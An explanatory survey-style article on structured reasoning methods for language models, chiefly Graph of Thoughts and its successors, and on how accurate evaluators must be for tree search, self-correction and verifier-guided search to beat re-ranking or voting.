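In Tree of Thoughts, each thought comes from exactly one earlier thought, so no step can combine two branches. If one draft of an article has the better opening and another has the better ending, the method has to keep one draft and drop the other. Three months later, *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit by letting a thought build on several earlier thoughts. The paper mostly uses this to divide a problem into parts, solve each part separately and merge the results.

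### Thoughts as vertices, dependencies as edges

Besta and colleagues define Graph of Thoughts as a tuple (G, T, E, R). G is the graph of all thoughts so far, T is the set of transformations that can change it, E is an evaluator that scores a thought, and R is a ranking function that returns the h best thoughts. Each thought is a vertex, and an edge from one thought to another means the program put the first into the prompt that produced the second.

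A transformation adds vertices and edges, and it can also delete some, for example to save space in the prompt. The main transformations are these:

| Transformation | New vertices | New edges | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | v₁, …, vₖ | from v to each of v₁, …, vₖ | five attempts to sort one list |
| Aggregation | v⁺ | from each of v₁, …, vₖ to v⁺ | merging sorted lists into one |
| Refinement | none | from v to itself | correcting a sorted list |

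With generation alone, a program can build only chains and trees. Graph of Thoughts mainly adds aggregation. Refinement was not entirely new, since Yao and colleagues had already asked GPT-4 to revise finished passages, though outside the search.

### A plan written in advance

The user decides the shape of the graph before the run by writing a plan, called the Graph of Operations, that fixes which operations the program performs and in what order. A controller then carries out the plan. At each operation, one module writes the prompts, another extracts the result from the model's reply, and a third scores it.

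A separate structure, the Graph Reasoning State, records which operations have run and keeps every thought with its score. The project's public code, *graph of thoughts* from the SPCL laboratory at ETH Zurich, saves this record to a file, so a user can trace a wrong answer back to the step that caused it.

Tree of Thoughts uses scores to decide where to search next, while Graph of Thoughts uses them only to choose among the candidates for each step of a fixed plan. If all the candidates for a step are bad, the program continues with the least bad one. Graph of Thoughts can merge branches, but as Besta and colleagues used it, it loses most of the ability to change its next steps in response to scores.

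### Sorting 32 numbers

The main test is to sort a list of digits from 0 to 9, with repeats. GPT-3.5 could not do this reliably for long lists because it wrote some digits too often or not often enough. For 32 numbers, the plan looks like this:

```
             ┌─ first 16  → 5 sorted versions → best ─┐
32 numbers ──┤                                        ├─ 10 merged lists → best → 10 repaired lists → best
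             └─ second 16 → 5 sorted versions → best ─┘
```

The language model does the splitting, sorting, merging and repairing. An ordinary function scores the results by counting errors:

error = X + Y

X is the number of neighbouring pairs in the output that are in the wrong order. Y compares how often each digit from 0 to 9 occurs in the input and in the output, and adds up the differences. In symbols, for an input a and an output b:

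X = Σ sgn(max(bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁, 0))

Y = Σ | (number of times d occurs in b) − (number of times d occurs in a) |, for d = 0, …, 9

Suppose the input is 3 1 3 0 2 2 and the model returns 0 1 2 3 2. One neighbouring pair is out of order (3 before 2), so X = 1. The input has two 3s and the output only one, so Y = 1, and the error is X + Y = 2.

The measure undercounts some kinds of disorder. The output 5 6 7 8 9 0 1 2 3 4 has the right digits and only one adjacent pair in descending order, so it scores a single error, although every number is in the wrong place. This matters little for GPT-3.5, whose mistakes were mostly missing or extra digits.

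Besta and colleagues print one complete run, in which GPT-3.5 sorted each half correctly in only one of five attempts. The four failed attempts at the first half all left out a 1, and the four at the second half all left out a 6, so a majority vote would have picked a wrong list for both halves. None of the ten merged lists was correct, but the best lacked only a single 1. Of the ten attempts to repair that list, eight made it worse, one still had one error, and one was correct. The correct reply included a false explanation that the list had been missing eleven numbers.

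The run succeeded because the program could identify the one good list in each batch. GPT-3.5's explanations of what was wrong with the merged list suggest that it could not have done this reliably on its own.

### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also make a theoretical case for graphs, based on two quantities. Latency is the number of steps needed to reach the final thought. Volume is the number of earlier thoughts that have a path to the final thought and so could have influenced it. A good structure should have low latency and high volume.

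A binary tree with eight leaves has one thought at the root, then two, then four, then eight. Each leaf is three steps from the root and has three predecessors, so no other thoughts in the tree can contribute to it. Joining the leaves to a mirror image of the tree merges the eight thoughts into four, then two, then one. This last thought is six steps from the start, and all 21 others lead to it. In a chain of 22 thoughts, the last thought also has 21 predecessors, but it is 21 steps from the start.

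For N thoughts in total, and ignoring constant factors, the comparison is:

| Structure | Latency | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | N | N |
| k separate chains | N/k | N/k |
| Tree with k branches per thought | logₖ N | logₖ N |
| The same tree joined to its mirror image | logₖ N | N |

The calculation is right, but volume counts all the earlier thoughts that could have influenced the result, whether or not they did. More influence is also not necessarily better, because a path can carry a mistake forward as easily as a good idea. A single chain has the maximum volume, yet it did much worse at sorting.

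The actual sorting plan is also far from the ideal structure. It uses 31 replies from the model, one to split the list and ten for each later stage. The program discards most of them before the next stage. The final list is one of the 31 replies, and only four of the others lead to it: the split, the two best halves and the best merge. The calculation also assumes that every thought takes the same time, but later thoughts in sorting are longer because a merged list is twice as long as each of the lists that went into it.

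### Results

Besta and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on 100 inputs for each of three tasks and on 50 for the fourth:

- sorting lists of 32, 64 or 128 digits;
- finding the intersection of two sets of 32, 64 or 128 numbers;
- counting how often each country occurs in a text;
- merging several overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one document.

When sorting 128 numbers, Graph of Thoughts had a median error about 62% lower than Tree of Thoughts and cost more than 31% less. Its improvement over a narrower and deeper version of Tree of Thoughts grew with the length of the list, from negligible at 32 numbers to about 61% at 64 and about 69% at 128. With 64 numbers, its median error was also about 65% lower than that of a single chain of thought, but the chain cost far less.

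In *Framework of Thoughts*, Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026) repeated the 128-number comparison on 50 lists, using a later version of GPT-3.5. Their plan for Graph of Thoughts splits each list into eight parts of 16 and merges them in three rounds.

| | Tree of Thoughts | Graph of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per list | 18.4 | 12.7 |
| Average errors after tuning the settings | 18.2 | 12.1 |
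| Cost per list | 15.9 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Time with one call after another | 452 seconds | 259 seconds |
| Time with calls in parallel | 39 seconds | 30 seconds |

Graph of Thoughts again performed better, with about 31% fewer errors at less than a third of the cost. The drop in errors is about half as large as in the original experiment, although averages and medians are not strictly comparable. Tuning hardly changed the gap, so the gap probably did not come from a lucky choice of settings.

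### What the comparison measures

The Tree of Thoughts baseline in the sorting experiment is quite limited. The Weights & Biases tutorial *Chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought, and graph-of-thought* reprints the code for this baseline and for Graph of Thoughts. In the baseline, the model writes 20 sorted versions of the entire list, the program keeps the best, and the model writes 20 revised versions of that one. Because the baseline never splits the list, the experiment compares a method that divides the problem with one that does not. Showing a general difference between graphs and trees would require a different test.

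A chain of thought can also divide a problem within one reply, without a graph of separate calls, because the model can read everything it has written so far. In their prompt for counting countries, Besta and colleagues tell GPT-3.5 to split the passage into four paragraphs, count the countries in each, and add up the counts before it answers.

Separate calls do let the program select the best version of each part. Suppose the model sorts each half correctly one time in five, as in the printed run, and that its attempts are independent. An attempt at both halves together then succeeds one time in 25, and at least one of five such attempts succeeds about 18% of the time. If the program instead keeps the best of five attempts at each half, both halves are correct (1 − 0.8⁵)² ≈ 45% of the time, with the same amount of sorting. But the gain depends on an evaluator that can distinguish correct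 halves from wrong ones.

### Scores that contain the answer

The evaluator in these experiments was very good. To score a sorted list, the program counts how often each digit occurs in the input. Those counts are enough to solve the task without the model, since the program could print each digit that many times in order.

For the other two exact tasks, Besta and colleagues define the score by comparison with the right answer. The score for set intersection is the number of wrong, missing and duplicated elements, and the score for keyword counting is the total difference from the true counts. These scores seem to guide the search as well as grade finished answers, because the plans in the appendix tell the program to score each attempt and keep the best during the run, and the paper defines only one score for each task. The sorting code also uses its error count to choose which lists to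 keep, and a separate test at the end records whether the final list is correct.

The printed run for set intersection fits this reading. GPT-3.5 made five attempts on each half of the second set. For one half, three attempts listed 14 twice. For the other, three attempts gave the same answer, which left out 3, and only one of the five was right. The program kept a correct answer for both halves. A majority vote would have failed on both, and a random choice would have succeeded on both only 8% of the time. So the program almost certainly used an oracle to choose among thoughts as well as to grade the result.

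This matters more for the comparison with a single chain, which had one attempt and no selection. It doesn't undermine the sorting comparison with Tree of Thoughts, which used the same error count to select its lists. It also limits what the results show about ordinary use, because people only need a language model when a program can't compute the right answer, and the search then has to rely on a worse evaluator.

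Document merging is the exception, since no simple program can do it. There, GPT-3.5 rates each draft from 0 to 10 for how little it repeats and how much information it keeps. The program queries the model three times for each rating, averages the answers, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. A draft with averages of 9 and 3 therefore gets 4.5, rather than the 6 that an ordinary average would give. The plan also uses aggregation for its original purpose, as the model writes several complete merged documents and then combines the best ones into a new draft. Besta and colleagues report better scores than with any of the other methods, but the same model wrote the drafts, chose among them and graded the result. Yao and colleagues had people compare the outputs for creative writing, but Besta and colleagues did not do this for the merged documents.

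### The case for decomposition

Besta and colleagues argue that a plan should divide a task until the model can usually solve each piece with a single prompt, and that combining partial results is usually easier than solving a large problem from scratch. They don't present sorting as a practical use of language models, but on this view it is a convenient test because the pieces and the errors are easy to count.

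Their printed runs suggest that the second half of the argument depends on the task. Combining two results in set intersection only means writing one list after the other, and all ten attempts were right, whereas all ten merges in sorting were wrong. Using smaller pieces also adds overhead, because every call repeats the instructions and worked examples, which can take up more of the prompt than the piece itself. In keyword counting, Besta and colleagues reduced this overhead by shortening the examples to match the pieces.

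The first half of the argument has held up better. In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026) tested two newer models on adding up lists of up to 48 digits. They stayed accurate on longer lists than GPT-3.5 did, but their accuracy still fell as the lists grew. Dividing a task still seems worthwhile with better models, but only for larger tasks. For arithmetic and sorting, though, running code is easier if the model can do it.

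### Who designs the graph

The other main objection is that a person has to know how to solve the problem before the run begins. A user who writes the sorting plan has already worked out the algorithm, and the model only fills in the steps. Riesen and von Niederhäusern add that a fixed plan suits only the expected kind of input and can't adapt when the model's output is unusually bad.

The taxonomy in *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, which comes from much of the same team as Graph of Thoughts, treats this as a basic difference between methods. It classifies a method by its shape (chain, tree or graph), by whether the structure unfolds within one prompt or across several, and by who derives the structure: the user, the model, or both. It also notes whether the method retrieves documents or uses tools. Fricke and colleagues apply an extended version to 15 methods, including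 these:

| Method | Shape | Prompts | Who derives the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | chain | one | partly automatic |
| Self-consistency | tree | several | partly automatic |
| Tree of Thoughts | tree | several | partly automatic |
| Graph of Thoughts | graph | several | the user |
| Adaptive Graph of Thoughts | graph | several | automatic |

Self-consistency counts as a tree because all its chains start from the same question. Graph of Thoughts has the most flexible shape of the 15 methods in the table, but its procedure is the most rigid because it is the only one whose structure comes entirely from the user.

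### Adaptive Graph of Thoughts

Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts*, leave the design of the graph to the model. The user supplies only the question and limits on size. The program then builds the graph one layer at a time:

1. The model proposes up to three thoughts for the first layer, each a smaller question or line of inquiry, along with a strategy for the layer.
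2. For each thought, the model judges whether it is complex. If not, the model answers it directly. If so, the program starts the entire procedure again with that thought as the question, and uses the answer from this nested graph.
3. Once the layer is complete, the model proposes the next one. It also chooses the edges, that is, which earlier thoughts each new thought should build on.
4. The program stops when the model marks a thought as final. If that has not happened after three layers, the program asks for a final thought anyway.

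In one example, the question gives the wavelength below which a quasar's light drops sharply and asks how far away the quasar is. The model proposed three thoughts, judged the one on light and distance to be complex, and worked through it in a nested graph. The next layer had a single thought that drew on all three answers. The model judged this complex too, and after a second nested graph it chose 8 gigaparsecs, which is correct. But the printed answer justifies the choice mainly by citing the typical distances of such quasars rather than calculating the distance.

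Adaptive Graph of Thoughts is better described as automatic decomposition than as search. It can merge results like Graph of Thoughts, but it leaves out most of what made Tree of Thoughts a search. It doesn't generate alternative versions of the same step, score them or drop the worse ones. Its "Eval" operation answers a thought instead of rating it.

Pandey and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, against a plain prompt, a chain of thought and their own earlier method, Autonomous Iteration of Thought, which asks the model follow-up questions in a loop. The table gives the percentage correct:

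| Test | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Iteration of Thought | Adaptive Graph of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA science questions, answers shuffled | 37.4 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 49.5 |
| GPQA science questions, original order | 54.6 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 55.1 |
| HotpotQA (several articles per question) | 72 | 75 | 76 | 80 |
| HybridQA (tables and text) | 68 | 64 | 77 | 84 |
| Crosswords, words right | 2.5 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
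| Game of 24, the 20 hardest puzzles | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 |

The headline result is that GPT-4o's score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 39.4% to 57.6%, a relative improvement of 46.2%. With the answers in their original order, GPT-4o mini answered only about one more of the 198 questions correctly. The right answer always comes first in that order, and the model seems to favour the first option, so the version with shuffled answers is the better test.

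The gains on HotpotQA and HybridQA depend on how the answers are graded. For the figures in the table, GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. When answers had to match the correct wording exactly, Adaptive Graph of Thoughts did worse than the plain prompt on both sets, 51% against 54% on HotpotQA and 45% against 55% on HybridQA. Exact matching is a harsh standard for a method that may give longer answers, but a measure of shared words also showed little difference. On Game of 24, the number of puzzles solved rose from two to ten, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

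Pandey and colleagues did not run Tree of Thoughts, Graph of Thoughts or self-consistency, so their experiments can't show that an adaptive graph is better than a fixed one, or better than asking the model many times. Their limits allow up to 100 thoughts per question, while a plain prompt produces a single answer. On crosswords, their simple loop did as well as the graph, and they accept that any method that allowed enough attempts might have done the same.

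### Successors in 2026

Fricke and colleagues built Framework of Thoughts as general software for such methods. While the program is running, an operation can add or remove only those later operations that depend on it alone. This rule lets the program run several operations at once without conflicting changes to the plan. The software also stores the results of earlier calls. In the Game of 24, where different branches often reach the same numbers, reusing results within a puzzle lowered the cost of Tree of Thoughts from 29.6 to 25.1 cents, and reusing them across puzzles lowered it to 16.1 cents. The experiments show that the software saves time and money, but they test its main feature, the changing plan, only to a limited degree. Of the three methods that Fricke and colleagues implemented, Graph of Thoughts has a fixed plan, while Tree of Thoughts and ProbTree, which divides a question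 into smaller ones, change theirs somewhat during a run. None of the three designs its graph fully automatically.

Other researchers have looked for the graph inside the model's own reasoning. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) describes a model trained to write its reasoning as numbered steps, each with a list of the earlier steps it depends on, so that one reply contains an entire graph. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) presents evidence that models represent such dependencies even when they write ordinary text. Linear probes could recover properties of the dependency graph from a model's internal activations, and strengthening that signal could improve the model's later behaviour. If so, a chain of thought is a graph written out in a line, and we can't infer much from the shape of the text about what the model can combine.

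Riesen and von Niederhäusern instead train a separate, very small neural network to build the plan. At each step, the network can add a layer of operations such as "split" or "sort", remove the last layer, or stop. Reinforcement learning rewards it for plans that lead to a correct answer. On five tasks, most of them close to the original ones, the networks solved 94% of problems of the sizes they were trained on, and 75% across all sizes, including larger ones. They learned to split larger problems more often, which a fixed plan cannot do.

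To save money, Riesen and von Niederhäusern used a simulation instead of a language model for both this training and the final test. They measured how often GPT-3.5 succeeded at each operation for each problem size, with 100 attempts per size, and then replaced the model with a random draw at that success rate. The simulation treats every attempt as independent, so a few more attempts will nearly always produce a success. Real attempts may be less varied, as when GPT-3.5 left the same digit out of four lists in a row. The network also receives a signal after each scored operation that shows whether the result was correct, so it can remove a failed layer at once. Its 75% was therefore achieved with an evaluator that never makes a mistake.

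## How accurate the evaluator must be: an experiment on database queries and arithmetic

A search that prunes branches can discard the right answer at any step, so the risk compounds with length, as it does in a single chain. If only one branch leads to the answer and the evaluator keeps it with probability 0.9 at each step, independently, the branch survives three steps about 73% of the time and ten steps about 35%. To match the three-step survival rate, a ten-step search would need an evaluator that keeps the branch about 97% of the time at each step.

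A second good branch would raise the chance that at least one survives ten steps to about 58%. This again assumes that errors are independent, but an evaluator that doesn't recognise a crossword answer will reject it on every branch where it appears.

The calculation treats the evaluator's accuracy as given. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) varied it and measured how accurate the evaluator must be for tree search to beat simpler methods.

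### One generator, three ways to use an evaluator

Chen and colleagues separated the generator, the evaluator and the planning method, meaning the procedure that decides what to do with the scores. The generator was always CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta. It wrote queries in the database language SQL for 400 questions from a benchmark called Spider and 300 from a harder one called Bird. It also wrote short Python programs for 500 of the word problems in GSM8K. They compared three planning methods:

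- Re-ranking: the generator writes five complete programs, and the one with the highest score wins.
- Iterative correction: the generator then revises the best program for up to ten rounds. The process stops early if a score exceeds 0.99 or if three rounds bring no improvement.
- Tree search: the generator writes the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time, and the search always extends the partial program with the highest score. To score a new step, the generator finishes the program from there in several ways, and the step receives the best score among these completions.

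The third method, which Chen and colleagues call a kind of Monte Carlo tree search, is closer to best-first search with simulations because it keeps the best result instead of the average and gives no bonus to branches with few visits.

The experiment set the evaluator's accuracy by using an oracle that compares each program's output with the correct output and computes a score s between 0 and 1. The oracle returns s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise, so at τ = 0.9 it inverts one score in ten on average.

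Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at every τ up to 0.8, then improved sharply and began to overtake them at 0.9. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until the oracle was perfect.

Tree search is so sensitive to evaluator errors partly because it scores each step by the best of several completions. Suppose a step is a mistake and all five of its completions are wrong. At τ = 0.9, the oracle has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of inverting at least one of their scores, which makes the bad step look perfect. At τ = 0.8, the chance is about 67%. Tree search runs this risk at every step, while re-ranking runs it only once per problem.

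Even with a perfect oracle, tree search did only modestly better than re-ranking. Tree search answered 76.2% of the Spider questions, against 71.0% for re-ranking, and 29.3% of the Bird questions, against 27.0%. Only the Spider difference was statistically significant. Some of the failures on Bird came from ties early in a search, when every completion may be wrong and score 0, leaving no basis for choosing between steps.

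Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods. With CodeLlama as the evaluator, it needed about 296 seconds per Bird question, compared with 17 for re-ranking.

The 90% figure is specific to this generator, these tasks, and an oracle that errs at random. A language model's errors have patterns, so a search can run into the same error repeatedly.

### Language models as evaluators, with and without running the code

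Chen and colleagues then replaced the oracle with language models. They asked each model whether a program was correct and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. To measure accuracy, they counted how often the right program scored higher in pairs of one right and one wrong program, so guessing would give 50%. This measure is comparable to τ because, if the oracle's true scores are only 0 and 1 and a coin toss settles ties, the oracle ranks the right program first with probability exactly τ.

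| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| … after running the code | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| … after running the code | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K was the only evaluator to exceed 90% accuracy without help. Chen and colleagues found it too expensive for complete searches, so they did not test tree search with the only unaided evaluator that met their threshold.

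The rows for running the code combine two changes. Any program that crashed got a score of 0, and the evaluator saw the output of the others. Rejecting queries that crashed accounts for 29.4 points of CodeLlama's 30.2-point gain on Bird. In half of a sample of its mistakes there, the model had preferred a query that could not run. On GSM8K, the same check added only 2.3 points, probably because a program with faulty arithmetic usually still runs.

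The better evaluators raised the final results too. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly with a version of CodeLlama that Chen and colleagues had trained to judge SQL:

| Evaluator | Planning method | Spider | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained CodeLlama | Re-ranking | 61.5 | 14.3 |
| | Iterative correction | 51.7 | 13.0 |
| | Tree search | 56.0 | 13.0 |
| … after running the code | Re-ranking | 70.3 | 23.7 |
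| | Iterative correction | 68.0 | 26.3 |
| | Tree search | 67.5 | 21.7 |

Without running the code, none of the three methods beat the generator's single most likely query, which was right 62.3% of the time on Spider and 16.0% on Bird. Running the code raised re-ranking's accuracy by about nine points on both benchmarks, and on Spider brought it within a point of its accuracy with a perfect oracle. Changing the planning method after that made much less difference, moving the results by less than three points either way.

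Running the programs also kept the evaluator from favoring broken ones. When asked to correct a program on GSM8K, CodeLlama often copied it and added an explanation in English. The explanation raised the evaluator's score because it shared words with the problem, but it also stopped the program from running. With CodeLlama judging its own revisions, iterative correction got 10.2% of answers right, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt. Rejecting programs that crashed and showing the evaluator the output of the rest raised iterative correction's accuracy to 42.2%.

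### Models that check their own answers

Revision had the same weakness on Spider. Re-ranking correctly answered 37 questions that iterative correction got wrong. On 15 of these, iterative correction wrote the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found this pattern in ordinary question answering. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems may push it towards one of them.

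Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%. Because the model never revises a right answer under this rule, revision cannot lower the score, and on multiple-choice questions even random guesses would raise it.

Other gains came from weak first prompts. On one writing task with fixed requirements, a clearer first prompt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

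Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, looked at problems where a program can check answers exactly. GPT-4 solved the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles that Yao and colleagues had used, coloured graphs so that no two connected points matched, and planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. A "mystery" version of the block task disguised the names of the objects and actions. The table gives the percentage solved:

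| | One answer | Up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 checks | Up to 15 rounds, exact checker | Up to 15 fresh answers, exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocks | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery blocks | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

In the third column, the checker told GPT-4 only that its last answer was wrong. In the fourth, GPT-4 received the original question again, with no record of earlier attempts, and did about as well. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the criticism matters little. Their results include one exception, in which the checker identified the first faulty step in a block plan and GPT-4 solved 87%, more than the 72% it solved with 25 fresh answers.

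GPT-4 judged 72.4% of proposed colourings correctly, but it rejected 113 of the 118 that were right. A program that rejected every proposal would have scored 76.4%, because most were wrong. A single accuracy figure can therefore be misleading for a search that prunes, since dropping the only good branch does more harm than keeping a bad one.

### Is a roughly helpful evaluator enough?

These results seem to conflict with Tree of Thoughts, which solved 74% of the same Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Tree search may need only a roughly helpful evaluator. It kept the five top-rated states at each step, so GPT-4 could underrate a good state without losing it if the state still ranked in the top five. In the self-checking loop, a single mistaken rejection was enough to make GPT-4 abandon a correct answer.

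The reply holds for short searches in which several branches are good. But a rough evaluator can also help re-ranking, which is a simpler method, so tree search has to make better use of it. Later work has tested this mostly with process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. Tree search depends on scores for unfinished solutions, which re-ranking doesn't need.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared these methods across 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the process reward model made for it:

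| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Best of 8 solutions, by final score | 72.7% |
| Breadth-first search, width 4 | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% |

None of the searches beat picking the best of eight finished solutions, and they generated considerably more text. The last row shows that the generator often wrote a correct answer that the evaluator failed to pick. The evaluator's scores were least reliable early in a solution, when tree search makes its most consequential choices. Their correlation with whether the answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

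Sampling more candidates per step did not help either. When the search always took the highest-scoring next step, its accuracy was 71.6% with 6 candidates and 71.2% with 20. Cinquin and colleagues studied a single pair of models, but *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar problem with others. In its tests, search guided by a process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20% when each method produced one solution. As the number of solutions grew, the search improved more slowly than repeated sampling and eventually fell behind, by about 5% on GSM8K and nearly 30% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

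More search can hurt because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours steps that the evaluator overrates. If 100 candidate steps are equally good, the highest score goes to the one that the evaluator overrates most. The largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates, and a search that keeps only the top scores will concentrate on steps whose scores are inflated by the evaluator's faults.

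In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) respond by using the scores only to set the probability that a step is accepted. The generator proposes one next step at a time, and each step gets two scores. The first estimates whether the step is correct. The second estimates whether the solution will succeed from there, because a step that merely restates the problem is correct but makes no progress. To train the evaluator that gives the second score, they had a model finish each partial solution ten times and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

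Suppose the generator is equally likely to propose two steps, whose acceptance probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7. A search of width one always takes the first if both are proposed. Fadeeva and colleagues' method takes the first about 53% of the time (0.8 / 1.5), so a slight error in the ranking has little effect. If the method rejects five proposals in a row, it chooses among those five at random, with better odds for higher scores. It builds several solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the answer. With generators of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, the method had higher average accuracy across five benchmarks than voting alone or several kinds of guided search.

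### Comparisons at equal compute

Whether a search is worthwhile depends on what other methods could achieve with the same computation. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a plain majority vote reached 88.2%. Counting only debaters would have hidden this difference, because three debaters write nine responses over an opening round and two rounds of debate. Pendurkar and Sharon also limited the number of model calls, but they compared search algorithms with each other, so their result does not show whether search beats voting.

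Counting the generator's output is not enough, because scoring takes computation too. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field, suggest that researchers report an approximate total:

C ≈ 2 · P(generator) · T(generator) + 2 · P(evaluator) · T(evaluator) + C(checking)

P is the number of parameters in a model, T is the number of tokens it processes, and the last term covers outside checks such as running tests. If the two models are the same size and the evaluator processes 40,000 tokens while the generator processes 10,000, a comparison that counts only the generator leaves out four fifths of the models' computation.

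The survey finds that tree search is worthwhile when a finished answer can be checked reliably, as in programming with tests or mathematics with numerical answers. Reported gains over a single attempt are often 10% to 40% there, but re-ranking or voting may have achieved much of the same improvement. On open-ended writing, the gains are usually marginal. Search also tends to waste effort or do harm when scores are only weakly related to correctness, when problems are short or easy, and when evaluation uses most of the available computation. In those cases the survey recommends re-ranking or a small vote. Otherwise, its rule of thumb is to use 20% to 30% of the computation for evaluation.

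Agents that look up answers can gain more accuracy by using extra computation to check answers than to search further. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), voting over 32 answers instead of 8 raised accuracy from about 10% to 15.2% and took about 370 more tool calls. Adding a verifier raised accuracy faster than more searching did.

### Newer evaluators and the 90% mark

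Whether models now exceed 90% accuracy as evaluators depends heavily on the task. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo already exceeded 90% on grade-school arithmetic. On database queries, GPT-3.5 reached 90% on Spider and fell just short of it on Bird, but both results required running the code.

Advanced mathematical proofs are much harder to judge. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell valid proofs from flawed ones:

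| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% |

GPT-5.5 would pick a valid proof over a flawed one about 76% of the time, if a coin toss settled the cases where it gave both the same verdict. That is well below 90% and close to GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on database queries. When GPT-5.5 also had to explain correctly what was wrong, its success rate on flawed proofs fell to 55.1%. Newer models may do better.

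The main type of error has also changed. GPT-4 rejected nearly all correct graph colourings, whereas several of the newer models accept most flawed proofs. Accepting bad answers harms pruning less than rejecting good ones, because good branches survive, but it makes the final choice unreliable.

Evaluators trained to judge single steps can lose much of their accuracy on harder material. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter process reward model had to find the first error in a solution. It scored 37.3 on recent, open-ended competition problems, compared with 78.3 on an older benchmark.

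Smaller models may be more useful as evaluators than their first results suggest. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones at judging competition proofs, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the problem here was therefore inconsistent judgment, which is easier to fix than a lack of mathematical ability.

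### Thought of Search: writing the search as code

For some problems, a search doesn't need a language model as evaluator. In *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), the model writes code for two functions before the search begins. A successor function lists every state one step away from a given state, and a goal test checks whether a state is a solution. An ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search then uses these functions without calling the model again.

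The argument rests on soundness, completeness and the amount of computation required. A sound successor function returns only legal steps, and a complete one returns all of them. A sound goal test accepts only solutions, and a complete one accepts every solution. If both functions are sound and complete, an exhaustive search gives only correct answers, and if it finds none, the problem has no solution. Tree of Thoughts offers neither guarantee, because the model may propose an illegal step or omit a necessary one.

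The number of model calls also differs greatly. Katz and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts makes up to 60 calls per Game of 24 puzzle, 15 for expansions and 45 for evaluations. At that rough rate, the full set of 1,362 puzzles would need more than 80,000 calls. With code, the number of calls does not depend on the number of puzzles.

The short first version, *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (2024), describes how this worked with DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The model's first goal test checked only whether the first number in the list was 24, so it would have accepted a state with 24 and 1 still left to combine. The user asked how many numbers a finished state contains, and the model corrected the function. In five trials, the model needed an average of two exchanges to write a correct successor function. Every version of the resulting program solved all 1,361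 solvable puzzles and correctly reported that the remaining one had no solution. Each version took between 3.6 and 6.9 seconds to run on the whole set, about as long as a single GPT-4 call. The later version of the paper reports 100% accuracy on four kinds of problem with a few calls each, while the methods it compares used hundreds of thousands.

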